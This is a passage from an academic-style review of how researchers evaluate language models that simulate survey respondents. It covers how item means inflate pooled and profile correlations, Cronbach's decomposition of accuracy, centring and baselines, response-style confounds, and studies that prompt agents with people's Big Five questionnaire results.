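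Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use this split to study simulated respondents. Their term "item-mean surrogates" refers to models whose apparent accuracy comes mainly from predicting item means. According to Ahn and colleagues, a related 2026 paper by Netzer and Sambandam, on synthetic data in marketing research, separates differences between questions from differences between people within a question.

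The size of the inflation depends on the questionnaire. With V_d still at 1 and an agent that returns item means without noise, the pooled correlation is 0.87 when the questions have very different averages (V_m = 3) and 0.30 when they have similar averages (V_m = 0.1). Two studies could therefore report very different pooled correlations for equally uninformative agents just because they asked different questions.

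A little real information about individuals may not raise the pooled correlation. Suppose a second agent's deviations have a variance of 0.25 and correlate 0.20 with the human ones. The covariance grows by 0.20 × √(1 × 0.25) = 0.10, and the pooled correlation is 1.10 / √2.5 = 0.70, slightly below the 0.71 of the agent that does not distinguish between people. The second agent would need an across-person correlation of about 0.24 to match that agent with this much variance in its deviations.

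Real models sometimes come close to the noiseless case. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer the same questionnaire repeatedly and examined one question about disliking change. The 30 employees who answered it averaged 2.07, with a standard deviation of 0.83. One model answered 2 in 552 of its 560 attempts. Its average of 1.99 was close to the employees', but the standard deviation between its simulated respondents was only 0.07. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points of the scale and spread its respondents more widely than the humans (0.95), but its answers correlated strongly with one background field in the profiles (r = −0.94) and only weakly with the actual respondents' answers (r = −0.10). Variation between agents therefore doesn't show that they reproduce the differences between the people they simulate.

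### The same effect with five trait scores

The problem remains when researchers combine items into scales, because trait scores have averages too. Suppose the first row below shows the scores of a respondent called Tomas, and the second shows the population averages. One agent returns the population averages for everyone. Another departs from them slightly, but in the wrong direction on every trait.

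| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Profile correlation with Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 | |
| Population-average agent | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| Wrong-direction agent | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.49 |

The population-average agent's correlation is 0.77 because Tomas, like most people here, scores higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness than on extraversion and neuroticism. The agent misses that he is unusually conscientious (0.5 above average) and unusually introverted (0.6 below average on extraversion). The other agent makes him less conscientious and more extraverted than average, but its correlation is still clearly positive.

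The correlation also depends on which end of a trait the questionnaire counts as high. If the researcher reports emotional stability instead of neuroticism, by subtracting Tomas's and the agent's neuroticism scores from 6, the population-average agent's correlation with Tomas rises from 0.77 to 0.92, although neither Tomas nor the agent has changed. An across-person correlation would stay the same, because it uses one trait at a time and the people's scores and their agents' scores would both be reversed.

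### From profile shape to Cronbach's four components

Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone simulated survey respondents. Budescu's *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* traces the practice of dividing a profile into components to Cattell (1949). The usual division, following Cronbach and Gleser (1953), has three parts. Level is the average of a person's scores, scatter is how widely they spread around that average, and shape is the remaining pattern of highs and lows.

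A profile correlation measures only the shape of a profile, because r ignores level and spread. The population-average agent already gets Tomas's shape partly right, so a correlation based on shape alone still reflects what he shares with people in general.

The next step came from studies of how well people judge each other. A judge would fill in a personality inventory as they thought another person had, and researchers took the agreement as a measure of empathy or social sensitivity. The judge's task was much the same as a simulated agent's. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded his better-known 1955 article, showed by algebra that such a score mixes several abilities. Let x be the human answers and y the predictions, with bars for averages over people, questions or both. The error on one answer is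 then

y − x = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳₚ − ȳ) − (x̄ₚ − x̄)] + [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)] + (y′ − x′),

where y′ and x′ are what remains after removing the person's average and the question's average. The squared errors of the four terms add up to the total squared error. In order, the terms measure:

1. Elevation, the error in the overall level of the answers.
2. Differential elevation, the error in predicting who gives high answers in general.
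3. Stereotype accuracy, the error in predicting which questions get high answers from people in general.
4. Differential accuracy, the error in predicting who is unusually high on which question.

A smaller value is better for all four components, which makes their names slightly confusing. In the table of four people in the first section, the mean squared error is 0.50. None of it comes from elevation or stereotype accuracy, because the agents match every group average. Differential elevation contributes 0.11 and differential accuracy 0.39. An agent that returned the three group averages for everyone would have an error of only 0.25.

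An across-person correlation reflects differential elevation and differential accuracy, while a profile correlation reflects stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. A pooled correlation mixes all three components. Overall elevation doesn't affect any of these correlations.

Cronbach tried the method on eight job candidates who had interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers to eight questions. On average, their predicted item means correlated about 0.7 with the actual means, but the correlations that measured knowledge of particular people were generally low, though positive. He treated the results as illustrative because the sample was so small, but they show how a judge can look perceptive by knowing how people usually answer.

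This kind of knowledge is also easy to supply. In a study by Lorge and Diamond that Cronbach describes, judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The poorest judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the true figures. After these judges learned the difficulty of a few items, their correlation rose to 0.73, as high as the best judges had reached without help.

### Why typical guesses can beat individual ones

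A judge with some insight into individuals can make larger errors than a judge with none. Suppose IQ scores have a standard deviation of 16 and a judge's estimates correlate 0.40 with them. If the estimates are spread as widely as the true scores, the root-mean-square error is 16 × √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.40) = 17.5 points. A judge with no insight who gives everyone the average has an error of 16. The first judge can minimize the error by shrinking the spread of the estimates to 0.40 × 16 = 6.4 points, which reduces the error to 14.7.

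Cronbach's general rule was that the spread of the predictions should equal the true spread multiplied by the correlation. Anyone whose predictions vary more than this loses accuracy. He pointed to evidence from N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger better by describing the typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual. He applied the same reasoning to teachers, arguing that they should adapt their methods to a pupil only as far as they can judge that pupil reliably.

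An agent that predicts less accurately than the average answer may still contain some information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues found that their predictions matched the right person better than other people, yet were less accurate than item means. In such a case, shrinking the agent's predictions toward the item means might give better predictions than either source alone. An across-person correlation can show that the agent holds this information even when a comparison of errors shows that it isn't useful as it stands.

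### Normative and distinctive similarity

Later work on personality profiles developed Cronbach's stereotype component into two standard terms, normative and distinctive. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* defines the normative component of a profile as the sample means of the variables and the distinctive component as the individual's deviations from those means. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, argued that researchers should report the overall similarity of two profiles, how normative each profile is, and how similar their distinctive components are.

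For Tomas, the distinctive profile is −0.2, 0.5, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, in the order of the table. The population-average agent's distinctive profile is five zeros, so its distinctive correlation with him can't be computed. The wrong-direction agent's is 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which correlates −0.99 with his, although its overall profile correlation was 0.49. A researcher who saw only the overall correlation would call this agent moderately accurate, even though every value in its distinctive profile has the opposite sign to his.

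People also vary in how normative they are, and the population-average agent fits typical people best. If a study finds that its agents are "more accurate" for some participants, those participants may just be closer to the average. Cronbach noticed the same artefact in a report that people who judge others accurately are also easy to judge. He observed that someone who uses the scale in the usual way will be easy to predict, even for a judge who has never met them.

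Wood and Furr (2016) examine this problem in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates Are Often Misleadingly Positive*. The average personality profile is also fairly desirable, so people who resemble it tend to report better lives, and almost any measure of similarity will therefore correlate with well-being. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* describes this "Normative Desirability Confound" as a problem for all global similarity indices and reports that controlling for it has become a methodological requirement. For simulated agents, the corresponding mistake would be to conclude that a model captures the individual traits of happy people better than those of unhappy people when it merely portrays everyone as fairly happy.

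### Removing the average answer

The most direct remedy is centring, which means subtracting each item's mean before calculating the correlation. In the opening example, this leaves only the human deviations and the agent's noise, so the pooled correlation falls from 0.63 to about zero.

A researcher can centre the agent's answers by subtracting the human item mean from both lists, as Ahn and colleagues do in their main analysis, or by subtracting each list's own item mean. If an agent answers a question half a point too high for everyone, the first method leaves that error in the agent's deviations. The error adds variance but no covariance, because the human deviations on each question average zero. The second method removes the error, so it gives a correlation at least as far from zero. It suits a test of whether the agent tells people apart, with the error in level reported separately.

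A person's general tendency to give high or low answers remains after centring on item means, so two lists can still agree because one person uses the top of every scale and another the bottom. Cronbach's fourth component removes this tendency by subtracting each person's own average after subtracting the item means.

The choice of which group's average to subtract also matters. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracts the men's average from men's scores and the women's average from women's scores before correlating partners' profiles. Subtracting demographic averages in the same way would show whether an agent adds anything to the demographic facts in its prompt. Suppose that age and gender account for 4% of the variance in extraversion. An agent that returns the average for each age and gender group will have an across-person correlation of √0.04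 = 0.20 without using any other information. This is evidence that the agent can tell groups apart, but the correlation disappears within each group, so the agent would not help distinguish two women of the same age. Similarly, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) finds that synthetic survey answers follow the expected answer for a profile more closely than they follow the matched person.

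Researchers do not need to centre the data if they calculate a separate correlation across people for each question and then average the results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes this per-question calculation as standard for agents that represent specific people. It prevents item means from inflating the correlation, but they can still inflate accuracy, the share of answers predicted exactly. If 70% of people choose "agree" on a question, an agent that always answers "agree" is right 70% of the time.

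When an agent gives the same answer for every person, the correlation for that question is undefined. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) marks a simulated trait as not available when all the simulated scores are identical. Suppose an agent gives constant answers to 40 of 100 questions and has an average correlation of 0.25 on the rest. Leaving out the 40 gives a result of 0.25, while counting them as zero gives 0.15. The lower figure is fairer for an agent that is supposed to tell people apart, and researchers should also report the number of constant questions. If those questions are simply left out, an agent could improve its average by giving everyone the same answer on the questions it predicts worst.

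The natural comparison for accuracy, error and any correlation over questions is an average-answer baseline, which predicts each person's answer from other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

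The baseline must leave out the person it predicts, or it will contain part of that person's answer. Ahn and colleagues divide their participants into five groups and predict each group from the averages of the other four. Leaving out one person at a time also works, but the predictions then correlate exactly −1 with the answers across people. For example, if four people answer 2, 3, 4 and 5, the averages of the other three are 4, 3.67, 3.33 and 3. The same happens in a sample of any size, so an across-person correlation for this baseline is meaningless.

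In their audit of decision models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend a wider set of comparisons, which includes the answer frequencies of other respondents, the model's own average forecast, a recalibrated version of the model and a second human sample of the same size. The model's own average is particularly informative because it shows how much the profile contributes. If replacing every individual forecast with that average does not make the forecasts worse, the model is not benefiting from the personal information in the prompt.

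### Other features that people and agents share

Item means are the most general source of inflation. Several more specific features of questionnaires and answering habits also inflate the correlation, and centring does not remove all of their effects.

| Shared feature | Correlation it raises | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse items left unreversed | Pooled and profile correlations over items | Reverse both lists, then centre |
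| Scales of different length or range | Pooled and profile correlations | Convert to a common scale, then centre |
| Agreement bias | Across-person correlations on scales worded in one direction | Balance the wording of the scale |
| Socially desirable answering | Mainly profile correlations | Centre, or control for positivity |
| Items that overlap between scales | Across-person correlations | Remove the overlapping items |

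Reverse items can create large differences between item means. Suppose that half the items on an agreeableness scale resemble "is helpful" and average 4.2, while the other half resemble "starts quarrels" and average 1.8. The item means have a variance of 1.44. With human deviations of variance 1 and agent noise of variance 0.25, as before, the pooled correlation of an uninformed agent is 0.71. After reverse-scoring, every item averages 4.2, so the item means have no variance and the correlation is zero. Reverse-scoring doesn't change the across-person correlation for each item if the researcher reverses both the human and the agent answers, but reversing only the human answers would flip its sign.

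Differences in the response scale can do even more. Suppose half the questions use a 1-to-5 scale and half a 0-to-100 slider, and that people's answers average 3 on the first (with a standard deviation of 1) and 50 on the second (with a standard deviation of 20). An agent that always chooses the midpoint has a pooled correlation of 0.86 with them, although it has learned only how the answer scales run. Summed trait scores have a related problem, because an eight-item scale answered at the midpoint gives 24 and a ten-item scale gives 30. Ahn and colleagues convert every answer x on a scale from a to b to a percentage of the maximum possible,

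100 × (x − a) / (b − a).

After the conversion, both kinds of question in this example average 50, and the inflation disappears. In real data, the questions would still have different average answers, so the conversion does not replace centring.

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It varies between people, so it can inflate an across-person correlation, and centring on item means does not remove this inflation. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across people, trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and every item on the scale indicates a high level of the trait. An agent that reproduces only the bias will then correlate 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.38 with people's scores. The agent could pick up the bias from earlier questionnaire answers in its prompt. It would also correlate 0.38 with any other trait measured in the same one-sided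 way, so the problem would show up in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

A balanced scale has as many reversed items as ordinary ones, so the bias cancels out in the total. The BFI extraversion scale is fairly close to balanced, with five ordinary items and three reversed. Only a quarter of the bias remains in its average, so the agent's correlation in the example would fall to about 0.10.

A language model might also lean toward agreement by the same amount for everyone it simulates. That would not change correlations across people. But after reverse-scoring, it would raise scores on ordinary items and lower them on reversed ones, and if people also lean toward agreement on average, correlations across items will rise. A researcher can check for this by giving the model statements with opposite meanings and counting how often it agrees with both. High internal consistency is no safeguard,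 because a model's items can also "move in lockstep", in the words of *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), when it answers from a stereotype.

Socially desirable answering means giving answers that make a person look good. Cronbach noted that the level of a judge's predictions may reflect how desirable the judge finds the other person overall. Socially desirable answering also helps shape people's average profile. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, a study of first impressions, reports that the average and the socially desirable profile are highly correlated. A judge can therefore match the average either by knowing it or by rating everyone favourably.

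*Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models default to socially desirable answers, so they can take the second route. Suppose an agent gives everyone the same flattering scores of 4.0, 4.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 1.5, in the order of Tomas's table. This profile correlates 0.88 with the population average and 0.49 with Tomas's own scores.

Subtracting the average profile removes the favourable shape that people share. *Similarity and Positivity* instead puts similarity and positivity into one model as separate predictors, which also shows how much positivity matters on its own. Neither method fully solves the problem if some agents are more flattering than others. An agent might pick up a person's habit of self-praise from the prompt and apply it to every trait, which is the halo problem described in the previous section. The comparison between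 traits is still needed to address this.

Overlapping items cause a different problem, because the agreement they produce is specific to the person. "Worries a lot", for example, could appear in both an anxiety scale and a neuroticism scale. Two ten-item scales that share three items will correlate 0.30 even if all the other items are unrelated, assuming equal variances. If the prompt contains someone's answers on one scale and the researcher tests the agent on the other, the agent could reach the same 0.30 by copying three answers. Centring, balanced wording and the average-answer baseline do not remove this correlation. The researcher has to remove items with the same or nearly the same meaning, or show that the agent outperforms a simple formula that uses the answers in the prompt.

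### When knowing the average answer is enough

An agent that can predict the average response to a new question has still learned something about people. Without any knowledge of how people respond, it would not reach 0.63 or 0.77. Much of social science and market research is about averages. For example, predicting which of two slogans a population will prefer does not require an agent that resembles Tomas.

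A fair objection to the average-answer baseline is that it uses other people's answers to the same question, and a researcher who already has those may not need a simulation. Ahn and colleagues note that Jia and colleagues excluded majority-answer baselines from their evaluation for this reason. An agent that falls slightly short of the baseline could still be valuable for a question nobody has yet asked. The objection limits what the baseline can show about usefulness, but it does not support a claim that the agent reproduces individuals' traits. An across-person correlation requires no such baseline, and it is zero for an agent that knows only averages.

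How much an agent must get right therefore depends on its use. Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels. Estimating a population mean requires accurate item means. Studying how opinions are distributed also requires answers to each question to have the right spread and shape. Predicting what a specific person will say requires capturing how that person's answers deviate from the average. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) also ties validation to the intended use, and describes a benchmark that does not treat individual prediction as the central criterion for studies of populations.

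An experiment on framing (the effect of wording the same choice in different ways) shows that digital twins can reproduce an average effect without reproducing individual differences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a standardised effect of 0.76 in people and 0.94 in their twins. The twins would therefore have been adequate for a researcher who wanted to know only whether the wording matters and in which direction. With the average of each experimental condition removed, the correlation between people and their twins was 0.003. The twins gave essentially no information about who departed from the average, so they could not stand in for the missing answers of particular participants.

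Even when only averages matter, a pooled correlation is a poor test of them, because it mixes in individual deviations and doesn't detect when the agents' answers are all too high or too low by the same amount. Comparing the agents' item means directly with the human item means is a better test.

Some population studies also need more than averages. To test whether conscientious people are less neurotic, a researcher needs simulated people whose traits correlate as they do in real people, which item means don't measure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that human answers correlate because of differences between people that a short profile does not record, so a model can reproduce the correlations only by inventing such differences. This produces the plausible strangers of the previous section, who may be good enough for a population study but cannot fill in Tomas's missing answers.

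## Agents given the person's own questionnaire results

The most direct way to tell a model about someone's personality is to put the person's questionnaire results in the prompt. The researcher then asks the agent to fill in another questionnaire and compares the scores. Correlations of about 0.90 are common in this design, far above the average of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found across 164 outcomes, but the prompt already contains most of the answer.

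### Two questionnaires in one model

The convergent-discriminant gap that researchers often use here comes from a study with no human respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues asked whether a personality test measures anything coherent in a language model, in a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI. To create variation, they began each prompt with one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Combining these with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They presented the items one at a time, so a model's earlier answers could not influence later ones.

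They then correlated the two inventories across the 1,250 respondents. The gap in the table uses the absolute values of the discriminant correlations, and they required it to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Convergent correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Six base models | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
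| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, failed completely. Among the others, larger models generally did better, and five met the threshold. The gap between convergent and discriminant correlations is worth reporting because a model with a higher convergent correlation can still separate the traits less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's convergent correlation is higher than Mixtral's, but its discriminant correlations average about 0.56, against Mixtral's 0.40. A model can also miss a fixed cut-off even when it tells the traits apart. Llama 2-Chat 70B missed the threshold by 0.01,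 although each of its five convergent correlations was the strongest in its row and column.

These results validate a test within a single model. The same model answers both questionnaires, so a correlation of 0.90 means that the prompts that make GPT-4o score as extraverted on one inventory also make it score as extraverted on the other. No human answers to either inventory exist for the persona who loves ravioli, so the agent's scores can't be compared with a real person's. Some of the correlation may also come from the instructions rather than the self-descriptions, because both inventories used the same instruction wordings, and a wording that nudges the model toward agreeing with items could shift both sets of scores.

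In a second experiment, they told the model to adopt one trait at a time at one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". For eleven of the twelve models, the average rank correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. *Vibe Check* (2025) also used two inventories and the convergent-discriminant gap, but to check control of all five traits at once, across 243 combinations in GPT-4o. Both studies test whether a model adopts its assigned traits. To test whether it then answers like a particular person with those traits, a researcher needs that person's answers.

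### Agents with real people's profiles

In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 role-play real people with diverse Big Five profiles. They describe the convergence between GPT-4's scores and the people's own as "remarkably high", and GPT-4's answers were more internally consistent than the people's. A second simulation replicated these findings, but the role-playing became less robust as the roles grew more complex. Adding demographic facts to the personality information changed the convergent correlations for some traits and helped the simulated scores predict outcomes outside the personality questionnaire. The prompt that best reproduces Big Five scores might therefore not be the one that best predicts other outcomes.

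*Designing AI-Agents with Personalities* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a very similar design and reports correlations for each trait. Its data come from 438 people who completed both the 60-item BFI-2 and the Mini-Markers, a list of 40 adjectives such as "philosophical" and "touchy". Each agent received one person's BFI-2 results and then completed the Mini-Markers. The prompt gave the 60 answers as numbers or as sentences ("I am very outgoing, sociable"), or only labelled the person high or low on each trait. The table shows the correlations between BFI-2 and Mini-Markers scores, first in the people and then in the GPT-4o agents.

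| Who completed the Mini-Markers | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Agents given answers as numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Agents given answers as sentences | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Agents given high/low labels | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

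The agents that received full answers followed the BFI-2 more closely than the people did, with a correlation 0.11 above the human average of about 0.80. People's scores on two questionnaires differ because the wording differs and because people answer somewhat inconsistently. An agent that behaved like its person would show the same differences, so the higher correlation is a departure from human behaviour. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models in the study, was closer to the human average, at 0.75 with numbers and 0.78 with sentences.

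For the agents given high/low labels, the correlation depended heavily on which input score was used. Their Mini-Markers scores correlated 0.88 with the labels but only 0.59 with the BFI-2 scores from which Huang and colleagues had derived those labels. The agents followed their instructions well, but the labels omitted most of the differences between people. Anyone who averaged above 2.5 on the five-point scale counted as high, so someone slightly below the midpoint received the same label as someone at the top.

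### Factors that are too tidy

Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's answers formed more distinct and structured factors than the answers of the people it was simulating. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, describe these factors as "unrealistically pure", with little room for the normal overlap between traits. For example, a person's answer to an item about worrying mainly reflects neuroticism but also reflects other traits and something specific to worrying, while the answer of an agent with overly pure factors reflects little besides neuroticism.

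The high/low prompts of Huang and colleagues show one way this can happen. The prompts gave GPT-4o agents a label and a few explanatory adjectives for each trait, and the single label for neuroticism determined an agent's answers to all eight neuroticism adjectives. Correlations between those adjectives ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 in the agents, compared with 0.20 to 0.76 in the 438 people. For example, being envious and not being relaxed correlated 0.96 in the agents and 0.24 in people.

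Such answers do well on the usual tests of a questionnaire's structure. Huang and colleagues tested whether one factor could account for the answers on each trait, using an index of fit for which 0.90 is a common minimum. GPT-4 agents with simple labels reached that minimum for four of the five traits, while the human answers reached it for none. An agent's answers can therefore fit the theory of the Big Five better than human answers do because they are less like a person's.

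When an agent's traits are too neatly separated from one another, its discriminant correlations fall, which widens the gap between them and its convergent correlations. A rule that sets only a minimum gap would count this as an improvement.

Giving the agents all 60 of the person's BFI-2 answers brought their internal consistency closer to the human level, but their factor structure still differed from that of people. For openness, a reliability coefficient based on the one-factor model was 0.76 in people and 0.70 in GPT-4o agents with sentence prompts. Despite these similar values, the adjectives' loadings differed. In the agents, "intellectual" and "philosophical" followed the common factor almost perfectly, with loadings of 0.99 and 0.98, while "imaginative" had a loading of 0.34. In people, the loadings were 0.51, 0.45 and 0.82 respectively. The first two loadings may be so high in the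 agents because one BFI-2 item in the prompt asks whether the person avoids "intellectual, philosophical discussions", so a single answer could determine how the agent rated both adjectives.

### From the Big Five to nine other scales

Asking the agent about something other than the Big Five is a harder test. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 20 Big Five answers from each of 816 Chinese participants, written as statements such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree". The models then predicted each participant's answer to every item on nine other scales, which the participants had also completed. These scales included measures of stress, anxiety, coping, self-compassion, resilience and risk perception.

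In their main analysis, Liu and colleagues correlated the scales with one another in the human data and again in the agents' data, then tested how well the human correlations predicted the agents'. For Gemini 2.5, the fit was very close (R² = 0.92), with a slope of 1.42. Two scales that correlate 0.40 in people would correlate about 0.57 in the agents. Every model they tested had a slope above 1, a pattern they call "structural amplification".

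Predictions for individuals were much less accurate. Across five models that received only the 20 answers, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.44. The best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people. Correcting for noise in the human scales, whose average alpha was 0.75, would raise its correlation from 0.44 to about 0.51. In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Liu and colleagues conclude that models "can precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits". Their structural result is impressive, but these correlations are too low to call the individual predictions precise.

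The two results can differ so much because the structural comparison does not match each agent with the person it simulates. Shuffling the 816 agents among the participants would leave the R² of 0.92 unchanged.

A model can also predict which traits go together without any information about a particular respondent. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions of these correlations by models, laypeople and academic experts. All the models did better than the vast majority of people in both human groups.

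A model with this knowledge may still simulate people with unrealistic traits. Carpi and De Vincenzo had GPT-4 Turbo answer a ten-item Big Five questionnaire as 150 imaginary Italian students, giving it only details such as age, gender, field of study and housing. The correlations between the agents' traits followed a pattern almost unrelated to that of 111 real students (r = 0.08). Liu and colleagues gave their agents real people's Big Five answers, so the prompts already contained some of the human pattern. The two studies used different models and questionnaires, so the contrast is only suggestive.

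Liu and colleagues defend their focus on structure by arguing that correlating predictions with actual scores would be misleading, because even a perfect reasoner could predict resilience only as well as the Big Five allow. This is a good reason not to expect correlations near 1, and to compare the agent with a statistical model given the same 20 answers. Liu and colleagues report that the agents' structural accuracy approached that of algorithms trained on the dataset, which is impressive because the agents had no such training.

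They suggest that the amplification arises because models act as "idealized participants" who answer without human noise. The agents' average alpha was 0.87, and correcting the human correlations for unreliability brought the slopes close to 1. When they kept only the 309 most attentive participants, the human correlations also became slightly stronger.

But amplification does not require psychological reasoning. Suppose that neuroticism correlates 0.6 with anxiety and 0.5 with stress in people. An agent that calculates both scales from neuroticism alone will make them correlate perfectly, while its predictions of individuals' anxiety and stress correlate only 0.6 and 0.5 with their actual scores. It leaves out everything else that makes people anxious or stressed, whether or not it is random noise. A linear regression does the same, and in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a regression's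 slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as they added noise to its predictions.

Their analysis of the models' written reasoning suggests that detail from individual answers gets lost. The models typically condensed the 20 answers into a short description, such as a person who is "sensitive, prone to worry", and answered the new scales from that. When the researchers gave the models only this description, the average correlations with people's scores fell by just 0.02 to 0.04. The models' reasoning relied on the same broad traits as a regression trained on the human data (r = 0.98), but the weight it gave individual items matched the regression's only weakly (r = 0.21). Two people with the same trait scores but different answers might therefore get very similar agents.

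### Why the design is circular

The correlations of about 0.90 compare an agent's answers with the trait scores in its own prompt. An agent told that someone is outgoing, talkative and full of energy only has to recognise that "extraverted" means much the same thing. Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the correlation may measure only this. In a second study, they generated BFI-2 answers for 200 invented people, using only summary statistics from the real sample. GPT-4o agents given these answers as numbers had an average correlation of 0.90 with their inputs, compared with 0.91 for the agents based on real people. Because the correlation is almost as high for invented people, it cannot show that an agent resembles a real person.

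The more relevant correlation is between the agent's Mini-Markers scores and the person's own, which we can estimate from the averages above. If the agent's departures from the BFI-2 score are unrelated to the person's, the expected correlation is 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73. Using the BFI-2 score itself as the prediction, without a language model, would give 0.80. To do better, the agent would have to use predictive information in the 60 answers that the trait scores leave out. The BFI-2 score is therefore the natural baseline for this design, just as the average answer is for profile correlations.

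The person's response style creates a second kind of circularity, because it affects both the questionnaire in the prompt and the one used to judge the agent. Suppose two unrelated traits each have a standard deviation of 0.8 across people, and a habit of agreeing with statements adds the same amount to a person's score on both questionnaires, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The two scores will then correlate

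0.4² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20.

An agent that copies the person's score from the first questionnaire to the second will reach this 0.20 even with no information about the second trait. A passing mood has the same effect if the person completed both questionnaires in one sitting.

### What would make the design informative

Testing an agent with a different questionnaire is only slightly more demanding if both questionnaires measure the same traits. Huang and colleagues chose the Mini-Markers partly because its single adjectives differ in wording from the BFI-2's longer phrases, but both measure the Big Five. Asking about constructs that the prompt doesn't cover is a stronger test, as Liu and colleagues' much lower correlations show. Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, likewise found that adding Big Five scores to demographics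 only modestly improved how well the personas matched individuals on 91 constructs.

Held-out questions can also reveal differences between agents that look the same on a second Big Five test. Huang and colleagues asked 276 Canadian university students, and an agent simulating each one, how they would act in ten short scenarios about risks and everyday moral dilemmas. Among the students, extraversion predicted risk-taking with a standardised coefficient of 0.24, holding the other four traits constant. Among GPT-4o agents, the coefficient was 0.81 when the prompt gave the BFI-2 answers as sentences and 0.10 when it gave them as numbers. The two formats had almost the same averages on the Mini-Markers, 0.90 and 0.91.

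The agents' average answers to the scenarios also differed from the students'. In a dilemma about a friend who cheats in a quiz, the GPT-4o agents with sentence prompts favored following the rules by 3.1 points more than the students did on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues attribute such differences to the safety training of newer models.

Testing agents on answers collected later would remove the influence of shared mood and reduce that of shared response style. For example, a researcher could build agents from BFI-2 answers given in January and test them on an anxiety scale that the same people complete in March. The agents' correlation could then be compared with three figures: the human retest correlation for the anxiety scale, the accuracy of a simple regression on the January scores, and the correlation when agents are paired with the wrong people. If the regression and the agents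 both reached 0.45, the language model would have added nothing except convenience. If combining the two gave 0.55, the agents' predictions would contain information from the answers that the regression missed.

Questions about behaviour would be an even stronger test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the Big Five answers of models with assigned personas barely predicted how those models then behaved (r of about 0.06 to 0.07).

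### What the design is good for

The design is still a useful test of whether a model can use personality information at all. If a model cannot turn 60 explicit answers into a matching set of adjectives, it is unlikely to do better with an interview in which the same information is implicit. For example, when GPT-3.5 received the answers as sentences, its neuroticism scores had a reliability of only 0.29, compared with 0.81 in people, so a researcher would know not to build agents on it for that trait.

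For the same reason, the result can serve as a rough upper bound on how well agents with less direct information will reproduce a questionnaire score. The bound applies only to that task, because an interview might reveal a recent divorce or a fear of flying, which could help an agent predict answers that it couldn't predict from Big Five scores.

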